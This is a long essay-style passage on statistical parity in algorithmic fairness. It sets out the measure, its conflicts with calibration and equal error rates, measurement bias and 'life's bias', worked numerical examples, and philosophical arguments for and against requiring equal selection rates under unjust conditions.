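# Statistical Parity Under Unjust Conditions: Correcting a Model's Outputs or Changing How Qualifications Are Acquired and Recorded

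## What statistical parity measures and how injustice enters the data

Statistical parity is a measure of fairness for decisions that select some people from a larger pool, such as hiring, university admission or lending. It requires the decision maker to select members of different social groups at the same rate. If a bank approves 40% of the men who apply for a loan, it must also approve 40% of the women who apply. The measure is also called demographic parity or independence, and it shaped much of the early work in algorithmic fairness, the field that studies whether decisions based on statistical models are fair.

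Models rarely satisfy statistical parity by accident. If one group has had worse schools or its achievements have gone unrecorded, a model that fits the data well will usually select a smaller share of its members. The hard cases for statistical parity are those where such injustice causes the gap in the data.

### The measure and its rivals

For two groups and a yes-or-no decision, the requirement is

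P(selected | group A) = P(selected | group B)

where the upright bar means "given membership of". Each side is a selection rate, the share of a group's members who receive the favourable decision. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2021), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, give the general version as well: a score satisfies the measure when it is statistically independent of group membership, so that knowing someone's score tells an observer nothing about that person's group.

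Checking statistical parity requires only the decision made about each person and that person's group, not how well the people selected do the job. In the textbook chapter *Classification*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan imagine a company that hires at the same rate from two groups but chooses carefully in one and carelessly in the other. The company satisfies statistical parity exactly, but the people it chose carelessly will tend to perform worse, and their group will end up with a bad track record because of how the company hired.

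US employment practice uses a looser form of statistical parity, the four-fifths rule, which appears in the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's 1978 guidelines. The commission plans to rescind the interpretive part of those guidelines, according to the National Law Review. Under the rule, federal agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of "adverse impact" (EEOC, 2024). If an employer hires half the applicants from the most successful group, a rate under 40% for any other group would generally count as such evidence. A smaller gap can still count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if it is based on only a few people. An employer can also defend a selection procedure that produces a gap by showing that it is valid for the job. Hertweck and colleagues describe the rule as statistical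 parity with some leeway, and they cite research finding that vendors of hiring software treat this rule of thumb as a hard constraint.

Unlike statistical parity, two rival measures take account of who is qualified. The first, equal error rates, requires that qualified people be rejected at the same rate in every group, and that unqualified people be selected at the same rate in every group. The second, calibration, requires that a score match the share of people with that score who are qualified, so that in every group, 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 are qualified.

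One might hope to satisfy all three measures at once. The obstacle is the base rate, the share of each group that is in fact qualified. A group's selection rate breaks down as

selection rate = (share of the qualified selected × base rate) + (share of the unqualified selected × (1 − base rate)).

If 50% of one group and 30% of another are qualified, and a model selects 80% of the qualified and 10% of the unqualified in each, it selects 45% of the first group and 31% of the second. The model's error rates are equal across groups, but statistical parity fails. When error rates are equal and base rates (the shares who are qualified) differ, selection rates can match only if the model selects qualified and unqualified people equally often, which would make it useless. Calibration, which for a yes-or-no decision implies that the selected are qualified equally often in each group, also fails here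 because 89% of those selected from the first group are qualified, compared with 77% from the second.

Statistical parity and calibration also cannot both hold when the groups' base rates differ. A group's average calibrated score equals its base rate. If both groups had the same distribution of scores, as parity requires, they would have the same average score and therefore the same base rate. A perfect model would satisfy equal error rates and calibration because it makes no mistakes, but it would still violate parity by selecting 50% of one group and 30% of the other.

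The conflict between the two measures became famous through COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, the news site ProPublica reported in 2016 that COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Yet Black and white defendants with the same score were equally likely to reoffend. Both findings could be true because the recorded rates of reoffending differed between the groups.

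Imposing statistical parity similarly changes how errors are distributed across groups. A comparison in *Classification* uses 2003 US credit scores for 174,047 people. When cut-offs gave every racial group the same acceptance rate, the false positive rate (here, the share of people with a serious delinquency whom the rule would still accept) was more than three times as high for Black borrowers as for Asian borrowers.

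### Four stages from potential to decision

It therefore matters a great deal why base rates differ and whether the data record them correctly. Both depend on the data-generating process, the chain of social causes and acts of measurement that produces the data a model learns from. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, built a framework for this chain to bring out the worldviews behind different fairness measures. They distinguish the features one would like to base a decision on, the features one can observe, and the decision itself. A college might want to admit applicants with grit, meaning perseverance towards a goal, but it cannot observe grit directly and would have to use something like a score from a self-report questionnaire.

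Their first category leaves open at what age the college should want to know. It might care about an applicant's diligence and intelligence at the time of admission, or about what the applicant had at birth, before family and school had their effect. Friedler and colleagues let one category cover both, because the mathematics comes out the same. Hertweck and colleagues separate the two, drawing on the philosopher John Rawls's distinction between native endowments and realised abilities. The result is a chain of four stages:

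1. Potential is what a person could become able to do, before upbringing, schooling and opportunity act on it.
2. Qualification is the relevant ability the person actually has when the decision comes.
3. The record consists of the grades, scores, files or labels that stand in for the qualification in the data.
4. The decision is what the model or the official does on the basis of the record.

Group differences can arise at each step. Hertweck and colleagues use the term "life's bias" for differences that arise between potential and qualification. In their hiring example, two groups start out with the same average potential as salespeople, but one has less money, so its members more often take odd jobs instead of unpaid internships. By the time they apply, they are actually worse at selling, on average.

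Life's bias is a descriptive term, so the differences it covers may be just or unjust. If it is wrong for people to act on gender stereotypes, the resulting gap in ability between men and women is unjust. On some views, a gap is not unjust if it arises because parents in one culture read to their children more at bedtime. Hertweck and colleagues also count extra medical spending on a population with a high rate of some genetic disease as life's bias, since it changes how potential turns into ability. Such spending is plausibly just because it reduces a disadvantage nobody chose.

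Measurement bias refers to differences between groups that arise when qualifications are recorded. A test that misjudges everyone by random amounts is merely noisy, because it blurs the differences between individuals without pushing groups apart. Friedler and colleagues measure this bias with a ratio. They compare the distances between people's qualifications with the distances between their records, then divide the distortion between groups by the average distortion within groups. A high ratio means that the measurement process treated the groups differently. They call this "structural bias", which is easily confused with injustice in the structure of society. As an example, they cite research suggesting that verbal questions on the SAT, the US college admission test, work differently for Black students, which casts doubt on the scores as a measure of ability. The same ratio, calculated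 between record and decision, identifies a decision maker who treats groups differently when their records are similar.

Measurement bias and life's bias can produce the same data. Hertweck and colleagues discuss a case from the philosopher Reuben Binns in which women have worse loan repayment records than men. Lenders may have overlooked men's late payments more often, which would be measurement bias because equally reliable men and women would have different records. Or women may more often be single parents and find it harder to repay, which would be life's bias. This second explanation may also be a case of structural injustice, which is unjust disadvantage that institutions and ordinary practices can together produce without any single wrongdoer. A lender who sees only the records cannot tell which explanation is right, or how much each contributes.

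Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, describe other ways that records can mislead. Credit files that count only loans from formal banks understate the reliability of immigrant communities whose members have often borrowed informally. Courts measure crime by re-arrest, so a group that the police arrest more readily will appear to offend more than others even if it offends at the same rate. Some outcomes are never recorded, such as whether the people a bank turned down would have repaid. Mitchell and colleagues add that even perfectly measured crime rates would reflect society's injustices, including its choices about what to count as a crime.

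### A worked example

Suppose two groups, A and B, each have 1,000 members and equal potential. Schooling leaves 500 members of A and 300 members of B qualified. The record lists 90% of the qualified people in A and 70% of those in B as qualified, and it lists no unqualified person as qualified. It therefore shows 450 qualified people in A and 210 in B.

There are 660 places, exactly enough for everyone on the list. Filling them from the list gives selection rates of 45% and 21%. B's rate is 47% of A's, far below four-fifths. Everyone selected is qualified, but the process has missed 50 qualified people in A and 90 in B. An auditor who assumed the record was accurate would find no errors in either group. Equal error rates measured against a faulty record therefore offer little reassurance, a point *Classification* makes about target variables that already reflect injustice.

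Under statistical parity, each group receives 330 places. A loses 120 places that would have gone to qualified people. B gains 120 places, and since all 210 of its listed members already have places, the new ones must go to its 790 unlisted members. Only 90 of those 790 are qualified, so if the decision maker draws at random, about 14 of the 120 people added will be qualified (120 × 90/790). The total number of qualified people selected falls from 660 to about 554.

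The figure of 14 depends on the random draw, and a decision maker with other evidence about the 790 could do better. Any search could find at most 90 qualified people, because B has only 300 qualified members for its 330 places. The four-fifths rule requires a smaller shift. Giving A 366 places and B 294 would pass, with 84 of B's places going to its unlisted members.

This is an output correction, which changes a model's decisions to meet a fairness measure but does not change the process that generates the data. Engineers can adjust the data before training, build the fairness constraint into training, or set a different cut-off for each group afterwards. None of these techniques changes group B's schools or records. An upstream intervention changes how people acquire qualifications, or how others record them, before the decision. The table shows what happens to group B if an intervention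 brings its record, its schooling or both up to group A's level.

| Change for group B | Qualified | Listed in the record | Listed, relative to A's 450 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 210 | 47% |
| Record only | 300 | 270 | 60% |
| Schooling only | 500 | 350 | 78% |
| Both | 500 | 450 | 100% |

Neither repair alone would meet the four-fifths rule if the decision maker filled the places by lottery from the list. The original gap between the groups is 240 listed people. Correcting only the records closes 60 of it, and correcting only the schooling closes 140. Closing the remaining 40 takes both repairs, because the extra 20 percentage points of coverage then also apply to the 200 people whom better schooling has qualified. With both repairs, the list holds 900 names for 660 places, and a lottery would give each group about 330. Those are the same selection rates that the output correction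 produced, but everyone selected is now qualified.

In real cases, the decision maker doesn't know the numbers for schooling and coverage. B would have 210 listed members if 500 were qualified and the record caught 42% of them, or if about 233 were qualified and it caught 90%. The first case is pure measurement bias and calls for better records. In the second, B's records are as good as A's and the whole gap comes from schooling. Selection rates are the same in both cases, so statistical parity requires the same correction. The example also treats the number of places and the yes-or-no choice as fixed, as fairness measures generally do. Mitchell and colleagues observe that a lender could instead offer longer loans at lower interest, and that no measure of how fairly it distributes its existing loans will show whether it should.

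Critics of statistical parity argue that correcting a model's outputs leaves the cause of the disparity in place, and that it is better to change how people acquire qualifications and how institutions record them. Defenders reply that members of the disadvantaged group have a claim to be selected at equal rates in the meantime, or that selecting them at equal rates is itself a way to change the causes.

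## Moral arguments for and against requiring equal selection rates

Whether a decision maker owes two groups equal selection rates depends partly on how well the records match people's actual qualifications. Friedler and colleagues identify two assumptions about this. The first, "what you see is what you get", is that records and qualifications are essentially the same. Formally, the distance between any two people's records differs from the distance between their qualifications by at most a tiny amount, such as 0.01. The second, "we're all equal", is that the groups have essentially the same qualifications, whatever the records show.

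These assumptions conflict only when the records show a gap between the groups. Anyone who believes that the groups are equal must conclude that measurement bias caused the gap. Hertweck and colleagues draw from this framework the rule that statistical parity should be enforced if and only if there is measurement bias and the groups are equally qualified.

Friedler and colleagues call a process fair if people with similar qualifications receive similar decisions, and non-discriminatory if the gap between groups is not notably wider in the decisions than in the qualifications. By these definitions, equal selection rates prevent discrimination when equally qualified groups have unequal records, because they keep the false gap out of the decisions. But when the records accurately show a gap, equal selection rates are unfair because they force the decision maker to treat similarly qualified people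 differently depending on their group.

Hertweck and colleagues object that these are mathematical properties with moral-sounding names, and that their definitions provide no moral reason to care about them. The rule also has a troubling result when injustice has affected people's actual abilities. Groups A and B in the earlier worked example had equal potential, but schooling left them unequally qualified, so the rule excludes statistical parity for them, however unjust the schooling was.

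### Extending the rule to unjust life's bias

"We're all equal" could also mean that the groups have equal potential, even if they are no longer equally qualified. On that reading, life's bias may explain the whole gap. One could still apply the original rule and reject statistical parity, but Hertweck and colleagues explore the alternative argument that life's bias and measurement bias are wrong for the same reason.

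They make the argument with Binns's case of women who have worse repayment records than men. If the records are worse because clerks overlooked men's late payments, a woman is denied a loan because of leniency towards other people. If they are worse because women are more often single parents, she is denied it because of circumstances that, by hypothesis, unjust social arrangements put her in. She is responsible for neither, and it seems unfair to make people bear burdens they are not responsible for. If that is why we should correct for measurement bias, we should correct for life's bias too.

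Binns, in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019), uses the case to show that a bank cannot avoid the moral question by comparing individuals instead of groups. A bank that considers the gap between men and women unjust could reweight its historical data to close the gap, or it could adjust for gender when judging which individuals are similar. Both approaches reflect the same moral outlook, and under either one a man could complain that he lost a loan to a "less qualified" woman. A bank that considers the gap just could leave individual features unadjusted or require equal calibration, and these two approaches also share a moral outlook.

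Hertweck and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the analogy between the two biases has a weakness. Someone with a faulty record can appeal to merit as well as responsibility, since she is as able as the person who was preferred, while someone whose upbringing left her less able can appeal only to responsibility. People who think jobs should go to the most able, however they became so, will therefore want to correct the records but not life's bias.

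Even those who accept the argument may not want to cancel every effect of upbringing. Luck egalitarians, who think inequalities are unjust unless people are responsible for them, can accept gaps that result from free choices. Rawls accepts inequalities that come from talent and motivation, as long as social class at birth does not influence them and institutions do as much as possible for the worst off. But two groups with equal potential seem unlikely to make different choices on average unless something outside their control influenced them, so luck egalitarians will consider few gaps between such groups just. Other theories allow more gaps, including those that arise because some parents read to their children at bedtime.

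Hertweck and colleagues conclude that statistical parity should be enforced if and only if the groups have equal potential and there is either measurement bias or unjust life's bias. Read literally, this rule is all-or-nothing. If injustice caused two points of a 20-point gap and innocent differences caused the rest, the rule would still require closing all 20.

### Two counterexamples

Hertweck and colleagues build the extended rule because it seems the most plausible moral reading of the earlier one, but they don't endorse it. They offer a counterexample in each direction, leaving measurement bias aside.

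Their first case involves a congenital disorder that causes severe pain and drastically shortens life. Everyone starts with the same risk, but it rises if the mother breathes certain pollutants during pregnancy. The population consists of a green group and an orange group. Discrimination has kept green mothers poor, so more of them live near chemical factories and cannot afford to move. As a result, more green children develop the disorder. An expensive therapy, given during pregnancy, cures it but causes a migraine about once a month. For a child with the disorder, the therapy is clearly worth the migraines. A perfectly accurate test identifies who needs it.

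Doctors who follow the test will treat green patients more often, which violates statistical parity. Yet the groups had equal potential and the injustice is clear, so the rule requires parity. Suppose each group has 1,000 pregnancies, and 30 green and 10 orange children would have the disorder. Treating 20 in each group would leave 10 green children without the cure and give 10 healthy orange children migraines. Treating 30 in each would give 20 healthy orange children migraines, and treating 10 in each would leave 20 green children with the disorder. Compared with following the accurate test, any equal treatment rate makes someone worse off and no one better off.

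Hertweck and colleagues conclude that nobody has even a preliminary complaint against the unequal rates, because each person does best under the accurate test. This argument is stronger than the usual utilitarian one, which accepts losses for some people if others gain more. The pollution and the discrimination remain unjust, but withholding treatment from green patients would not correct either injustice.

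One objection is that this therapy harms people who do not need it, while the decisions people usually debate distribute something good. Hertweck and colleagues reply that many of those decisions carry similar risks. A student may suffer at a university that is too demanding, and a person who reoffends on parole may return to prison with a worse criminal record.

This reply works for parole and probably for loans, but the example is also unusual because everyone who needs the therapy gets it. If two people would benefit from the same job, the one who is rejected would prefer a different outcome, even if the employer judged both of them perfectly. The counterexample refutes the rule as a universal claim, which is all Hertweck and colleagues intend, but it doesn't settle whether statistical parity is owed when people compete for a limited number of places.

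Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022), in *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?*, respond by adding a stage after the decision to account for how it benefits or harms the person. They contrast medical treatment with a shortlist for job interviews, where they assume every applicant is qualified enough to benefit from an interview. If groups have equal potential and everyone selected benefits, sharing the benefit according to potential results in statistical parity. This doesn't hold if the benefit depends on a person's actual condition, as it does in medicine. Loans are similar to medical treatment, because a borrower who defaults is worse off than one the bank turned down. Under this amendment, much of the rule still applies to hiring, but it no longer applies to medicine or lending.

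In the second counterexample, by contrast, statistical parity seems right although nobody has suffered an injustice. After a flood, a system decides where to send drones to rescue people from drowning. Most orange people live in the crowded city and most green people in the suburbs. A drone sent to the city is much more likely to save someone, so a system that maximises the number of lives saved will send most drones there. Orange people might then be ten times as likely to survive as green people.

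Hertweck and colleagues also consider a version of the story without injustice. Nobody pressured anyone to live in either place, and the groups separated because people had a slight, innate preference for neighbours from their own group. They still think the green group has a claim to equal rates of rescue, since everyone needs saving equally and nobody should die because they live in a thinly populated area. They admit that the argument for equal rates is weaker here than in the first case. Utilitarians will object that fewer people are rescued under equal rates, and Hertweck and colleagues favour a compromise between equal rates and the greatest number of rescues.

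There is also reason to doubt that the case is about groups. Suppose that each group has 1,000 people in danger, that 900 of the orange people and 100 of the green people are in the city, and that the drones can rescue 200 people. Rescuing all 100 green people in the city and 100 of the orange people there would give both groups a survival rate of 10%, so statistical parity would hold even if no drones went to the suburbs. The intuition behind the example seems to be that each person should have a similar chance of rescue wherever they live, which would lead to equal rates for the two groups.

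### Who should put the gap right

If the history of a gap doesn't settle what a decision maker owes, part of the remaining disagreement is about who should close the gap. In *Relative notions of fairness*, another chapter of their textbook, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan distinguish three views of equal opportunity, which differ on this question.

On the narrow view, decision makers should treat people similarly if they are similar now, so an employer who hires only people with the necessary training does nothing wrong, even if one group has had less access to training. On the middle view, decision makers should discount differences that come from past injustice, so a university should read an applicant's grades in light of their opportunities. Texas does something like this by guaranteeing places at state-funded universities to students in the top 10% of their high school class, whatever school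 they attended. On the broad view, society should give people of similar ability and ambition similar prospects throughout their lives, for instance by funding schools in poor areas at the same level as schools in rich ones.

| View | What it requires | Who bears the cost | Closest statistical measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Similar treatment of people who are similarly qualified now | No one | Similar decisions for similar individuals |
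| Middle | Discounting differences that past injustice caused | The decision maker, who may pass it on to applicants | Various, including equal error rates |
| Broad | Equal prospects for people of equal ability and ambition | Taxpayers | Statistical parity |

Statistical parity constrains particular decisions, whereas the broad view concerns the design of schools and other basic institutions. Both involve a proportional distribution of resources, and Barocas and colleagues call the connection "tenuous but discernible". The standard objection to equal outcomes is that people differ in ability and ambition, but these differences may cancel out across large groups. If they do, unequal outcomes between groups suggest that opportunities were unequal at some earlier point.

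Unequal selection rates can be evidence of injustice, which is a good reason to measure them but a weaker reason to equalise them. On the broad view of equal opportunity, the government should repair the schools, at taxpayers' expense, before people apply for jobs or loans. Someone who holds this view could treat a gap in a bank's approval rates as evidence of injustice and still deny that the bank should close it. Barocas and colleagues add that equal decisions now may not lead to equal outcomes later, and that the same decision can be worth different amounts to different groups. For example, targeted advertisements may tell wealthy people about useful products while steering poor people towards payday loans.

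The middle view gives decision makers a duty of their own, but it is hard to say how far that duty goes. Taken to its conclusion, it could require a bank to make a large loan to someone who cannot repay it, because that person could have repaid it in a just world. Barocas and colleagues cite the economist John Roemer, who says the disagreement is about "when the competition starts". Few people think that school leavers have competed on equal terms, but many more would say that candidates for a senior job have, since they have had years to show what they can do. An applicant who loses a place to someone with weaker qualifications may reasonably believe that the fair competition had already begun.

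Arif Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich (2021), in *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity*, describe how computer scientists turned Rawls's theory of upbringing into a constraint on decisions. By the time a model assesses people, it is too late to give them better childhoods, so researchers reinterpreted Rawls as requiring the competition itself to measure talent and motivation, excluding advantages people had acquired earlier. If talent and motivation are equally common in every group, every group should then succeed at the same rate. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) reproduces a proof that Rawlsian equality of opportunity and statistical parity are equivalent. Arif Khan and colleagues distrust such proofs because the mathematics hides the moral choices behind it, and the largest choice in this case was to move the remedy from childhood to the moment of decision.

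They also find the narrow view inadequate on its own. They borrow a thought experiment from the philosopher Bernard Williams about a society where any child may compete to become a warrior, but only warriors' children get enough food and training to win. The contest is fair, but the same families keep winning. Success also brings further advantages. If a bank gives its male employees larger portfolios and faster promotion, they will be better qualified for the next senior post, and a fair contest for that post will hide the original discrimination. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson calls this "discrimination laundering".

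### The case for equal rates in the meantime

Foulds and Pan, in *Are Parity-Based Notions of AI Fairness Desirable?* (2020), defend statistical parity as a reasonable response to unjust social conditions. They quote a paraphrase of a speech that President Lyndon Johnson gave at Howard University in 1965. In the paraphrase, two people run a hundred-yard race, one of them in shackles. When the judges stop the race, the shackled runner has covered 10 yards and the other 50. If the judges only removed the shackles and resumed the race, the shackled runner would still be 40 yards behind. Justice seems to require letting that runner catch up or restarting the race.

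The same paraphrase includes other runners who carried lighter burdens and are only 10 or 20 yards behind, as many white working-class Americans felt they were. They present a difficulty for statistical parity, because a rule that equalises selection rates between racial groups does nothing for them and may leave fewer of them selected. Foulds and Pan suggest defining groups more finely, though this helps only with disadvantages that someone has measured. They report that when they enforced a version of parity across intersecting groups, results improved for almost every subgroup.

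Decision makers often cannot tell whether a gap is just. In their most distinctive argument, Foulds and Pan conclude that closing a gap minimises expected harm if it is at least as likely to be unjust as just. Closing a just gap harms the advantaged group, and leaving an unjust one harms the disadvantaged group, but advantaged people usually have more resources and can better absorb a loss. Foulds and Pan note that US employment law also puts the burden on the employer to justify a disparity once a plaintiff has demonstrated it.

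The reasoning is easy to put in symbols. Let p be the probability that the gap is unjust, D the harm to the disadvantaged group from wrongly leaving it, and A the harm to the advantaged group from wrongly closing it. Closing the gap is better when

p × D > (1 − p) × A.

If D is twice A, the argument can support intervention whenever the probability that the gap is unjust exceeds one third, even though the gap may be more likely to be just. But it assumes that a mistaken correction harms the advantaged group, which may be false for loans that people cannot repay. It also compares statistical parity only with doing nothing. Foulds and Pan allow for both problems in their guidelines. They recommend equal error rates where the harm comes from wrong predictions, as with the congenital disorder, and they prefer any other intervention that suits the context better. They also advise developers to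 improve parity only as far as they can while keeping, say, 95% of a model's original accuracy, unless there is strong evidence that most of the gap is unjust.

Other critics object that statistical parity permits obvious abuses. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues describe three in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011). An organisation that knows nothing about a group's culture may select the wrong members of it. A hostile organisation may deliberately choose unqualified members so that it can point to their failure. A decision maker may treat a group equally overall while mistreating some of its members. For instance, a rule that accepts only Black men and white women could select half of each race and half of each gender while rejecting every Black woman.

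These cases show that statistical parity is not enough for fairness, but not that it is never required. Foulds and Pan similarly reply that no single measure can prevent all bad behaviour. Tim Räz also defends statistical parity against its critics in *Group Fairness: Independence Revisited* (2021). Foulds and Pan object to a blog post in which Moritz Hardt, one of Dwork's co-authors, called papers that adopt statistical parity as a general measure of fairness "fundamentally flawed". But their dispute is narrower than its tone suggests, because Hardt allowed in the same passage that the measure is not unreasonable for some applications, and Foulds and Pan claim only that it is right for some.

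Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell give a legal version of the defence in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*. They argue that European Union non-discrimination law aims at substantive equality, which means both stopping present discrimination and changing society so that people really have equal chances. They therefore divide fairness measures into those that preserve existing bias and those that transform it, and recommend the second kind. The Oxford Internet Institute explains that bias-transforming measures do not take the status quo as a neutral starting point. Developers who use them have to decide explicitly which biases a system should exhibit and whether the law can justify them.

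Even a perfect model violates statistical parity when base rates differ, and someone then has to defend the gap in selection rates or reduce it. The same model would satisfy a requirement of equal error rates without anyone asking whether the outcomes were just. This supports using statistical parity to prompt decision makers to justify gaps. It doesn't imply that every gap must be eliminated, since the decision maker may have a good justification.

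Buijsman (2023), in *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs*, distinguishes more firmly between cases where parity is owed and cases where it isn't. He starts from two of Rawls's principles. Fair equality of opportunity governs access to positions in society, and it takes priority over the difference principle, which permits other inequalities only if they benefit the worst off. Hiring and education are the clearest examples of access to positions. Assuming that talent is equally distributed, equal opportunities would produce equal selection rates in these areas, either overall or among people who are alike in some relevant respect. Buijsman thinks that until opportunities are equal, enforcing such rates may be the best way to make them more equal, even if the algorithm becomes somewhat less accurate. He adds that there may be better remedies than constraining the algorithm.

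For other goods, Buijsman would choose whatever leaves the worst-off group with the highest long-term welfare. He applies this to Zou and Khern-am nuai's study of mortgage applications, in which a fairness technique cut the difference in selection rates from 17.4 to 1.46 percentage points. The number of Black applicants approved rose from 4,722 to 12,494, while their average loan fell from about $258,000 to $164,000, so total lending to them rose from roughly $1.2 billion to $2.0 billion. But the overall false positive rate, the rate at which the model approved loans it should have refused, rose by 362%. Zou and Khern-am nuai did not report how many of the newly approved Black applicants were approved in error. Buijsman thinks it plausible that the group ended up worse off, in which case the difference principle would favour the model with less equal selection rates.

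His division leaves some hard cases, such as health care, which might be one good among others or so basic to taking up any position that equal opportunity covers it. Still, he divides cases in nearly the same way as Weerts and colleagues, who ask who benefits. On both approaches, the case for statistical parity is strongest in selection for jobs and education and weakest in lending.

### Reaching equality by making people worse off

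The mortgage lender moved towards parity by approving more people, but a lender can also reach it by approving fewer. If a bank approves 40% of men and 25% of women, it can satisfy statistical parity by turning men away until it approves 25% of each, without any woman benefiting. This is a case of levelling down, an old worry about egalitarianism that Weerts and colleagues trace to the philosopher Derek Parfit. The worry is that one can always create equality by bringing the better off down to the level of the worse off.

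Weerts and colleagues discuss levelling down in connection with equal error rates. If a diagnostic model works better for one group and nobody can improve it for the other, the only way to equalise the errors is to make random mistakes about the first group. Foulds and Pan give an example about selection rates, a satirical thought experiment in which an algorithm chooses which old people to turn into food and chooses white men most often. Engineers make it fair by having it kill more women and transgender and non-binary people.

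Foulds and Pan answer that developers who see such a result should not build the model. This is a reasonable reply to the worry about levelling down in lending. A regulator could require equal rates and forbid a lender to reach them by cutting approvals. The lender would then have to approve more women, and whether this helped them would depend on their ability to repay. The lender might find more women who could repay if measurement bias had hidden many reliable borrowers. But if the women it had turned down could not afford the loans, it would have to either refuse other applicants for no good reason or approve loans that would harm the women who took them.

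Levelling down in this sense cannot happen when the number of places is fixed and the decision maker fills them all, because each place that one applicant loses goes to another. The objection is therefore much more serious for loans and medical treatment than for university admissions. In admissions, the complaint comes instead from the applicants who lose their places.

### Fair procedures and just distributions

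In *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, Hinsch (2026) thinks defenders of statistical parity are right to worry about unequal outcomes but wrong to call them unfair treatment. He separates procedural fairness, which concerns how a decision maker treats individuals, from distributive justice, which concerns who ends up with what.

Hinsch proposes a single formal test for procedural fairness, that predictions be equally reliable in every group. A bank that rejects applicants it expects to default uses a model because it does not know who is reliable. It knows only whom the model has flagged. Hinsch therefore argues that the relevant risk is the share of flagged applicants who would have repaid, not the share of reliable borrowers who are rejected. The procedure does not discriminate, on his test, if this share is equal across groups and so is the share of approved applicants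 who default. If women repay less often, a model that passes may approve fewer of them. The single parents in Binns's case would likewise have no procedural complaint.

An applicant might answer that she knows she is reliable, and that she cares most about how often the bank rejects people like her. Hinsch discusses a similar case, in which an airline passenger knows that he is not carrying a bomb. Hinsch replies that security staff cannot have a general duty to ignore their own reasonable expectations just because a passenger knows better.

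Hinsch also rejects the idea of fairness to groups. Employers hire individuals, and if each individual has been treated fairly, it would be puzzling to say that the group has not. This is a good objection to treating groups as having claims of their own. It has less force against Hertweck and colleagues' responsibility argument, in which each woman who is disadvantaged by circumstances she did not choose has her own complaint.

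His test also depends on good data, which he acknowledges by assuming that the information is reliable and representative. In the example of groups A and B, if an employer hires everyone on the faulty list, everyone hired is qualified. Among those rejected, about 9% of A's members and 11% of B's are also qualified. Hinsch allows tolerable differences, so the procedure might well pass his test, even though the list leaves out qualified members of B three times as often as qualified members of A.

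Hinsch thinks that justice requires fair procedures, proportionate burdens on individuals, and results that fit into a just overall distribution. On burdens, he notes that a low credit rating may do far more damage to a poor person than to a well-paid professional. A gap that remains under fair procedures can still be unjust, and society may then need redistribution or other measures that address it directly.

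Hinsch comes close to endorsing a kind of parity for senior management and political leadership. People in these positions make decisions that affect everyone, and their judgement tends to reflect the interests of the groups they come from. He suggests that everyone therefore has a claim to proportional representation of their group. Statistical parity would not secure this, because it compares selection rates only among people who apply. If women make up 20% of the applicants for executive posts, equal selection rates will give them about 20% of the posts. To reach half, a company would have to select women at four times the rate of men, or more women would have to apply.

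## The objection that equal selection rates leave the causes in place

A company that wants more women among its executives can select women at a higher rate, or it can find out why so few apply and change that. Critics of statistical parity think that people who care about injustice should do the second. Their objection has five premises:

1. When injustice causes a gap in selection rates, the wrong lies in the social processes that produced the gap.
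2. Equalising the selection rates leaves those processes unchanged.
3. Other interventions would change them, by altering how people acquire qualifications or how institutions record them.
4. Equalising selection rates makes those interventions less likely.
5. Changing the causes matters more than whatever equal selection rates would achieve in the meantime.

If all five are true, people who want to remedy the injustice should intervene upstream instead of equalising selection rates. Without the last two, the argument shows only that equal selection rates are not enough. Many defenders would agree, and Buijsman allows that there may be better remedies. The critics discussed below each support part of the argument, but some would adjust decisions even more than statistical parity requires.

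### Where the injustice lies

Premise 1 draws mainly on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who argued that oppression often has no identifiable oppressor. Kong (2022), in *Are “Intersectionally Fair” AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?*, quotes her view that oppression arises from "the normal processes of everyday life", such as unquestioned habits, stereotypes, bureaucratic rules and markets. Such structural injustice works by creating social positions that carry advantages and disadvantages.

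Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach (2021), in *Proceed with Caution*, apply this account to a US mortgage lender whose model predicts repayment very accurately. One applicant is a single mother who has gaps in her employment because she could not find affordable, reliable childcare near her home or work. She really is a high credit risk. Her employers, the local nurseries and the lender may all have followed ordinary rules, so there may be nobody to accuse of mistreating her.

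Young objected that theories that treat justice as the proper distribution of benefits distract from the institutions that shape the distribution, and that they treat opportunities like goods to be handed out. For Young, opportunity is "a concept of enablement rather than possession". People have opportunities when their circumstances let them do things, so one has to examine those circumstances as well as who ends up with what.

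The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh applies this criticism to fairness measures in *Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice* (2022). She argues that because most of these measures rest on ideals of distributive justice, researchers who rely on them overlook structural injustice. Statistical parity is a clear case because it compares only the selection rates of groups. A bank could equalise its approval rates for men and women while childcare stayed as scarce as before.

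Premise 1 is too simple, though, if it means that the decision maker's own conduct can't be criticized. In *A broader view of discrimination*, another chapter of their textbook, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan imagine a society where children from richer families get a better education and therefore better job skills. A model that predicts performance from education will accurately rank these children higher. If every employer uses such a model, the same families will keep getting the better jobs, as in Williams's society of warriors, because each hiring decision carries an advantage from one stage of life or one generation to the next.

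Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach go further and call the lender's procedure itself unjust. Philosophers widely agree that a just procedure treats like cases alike, and the lender appears to do this by giving the same answer to everyone with the same credit risk. But another applicant could have the single mother's credit risk without having faced comparable disadvantages. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach deny that these two cases are alike, because injustice explains only the single mother's risk. Under unjust conditions, they argue, a procedure must take account of how injustice has affected people, and the people who rely on a model must scrutinise its results with the aim of reducing injustice. Hinsch, by contrast, would find no fault with the procedure as long as the predictions were equally reliable in every group.

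Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach's argument doesn't directly imply statistical parity. A lender could equalise approval rates by approving more wealthy women, without helping the single mother. It also doesn't follow that the lender should approve her, since a default would leave her worse off. They add that changing laws and institutions may often be better than looking for an algorithmic remedy.

### Treating the gap as the thing to close

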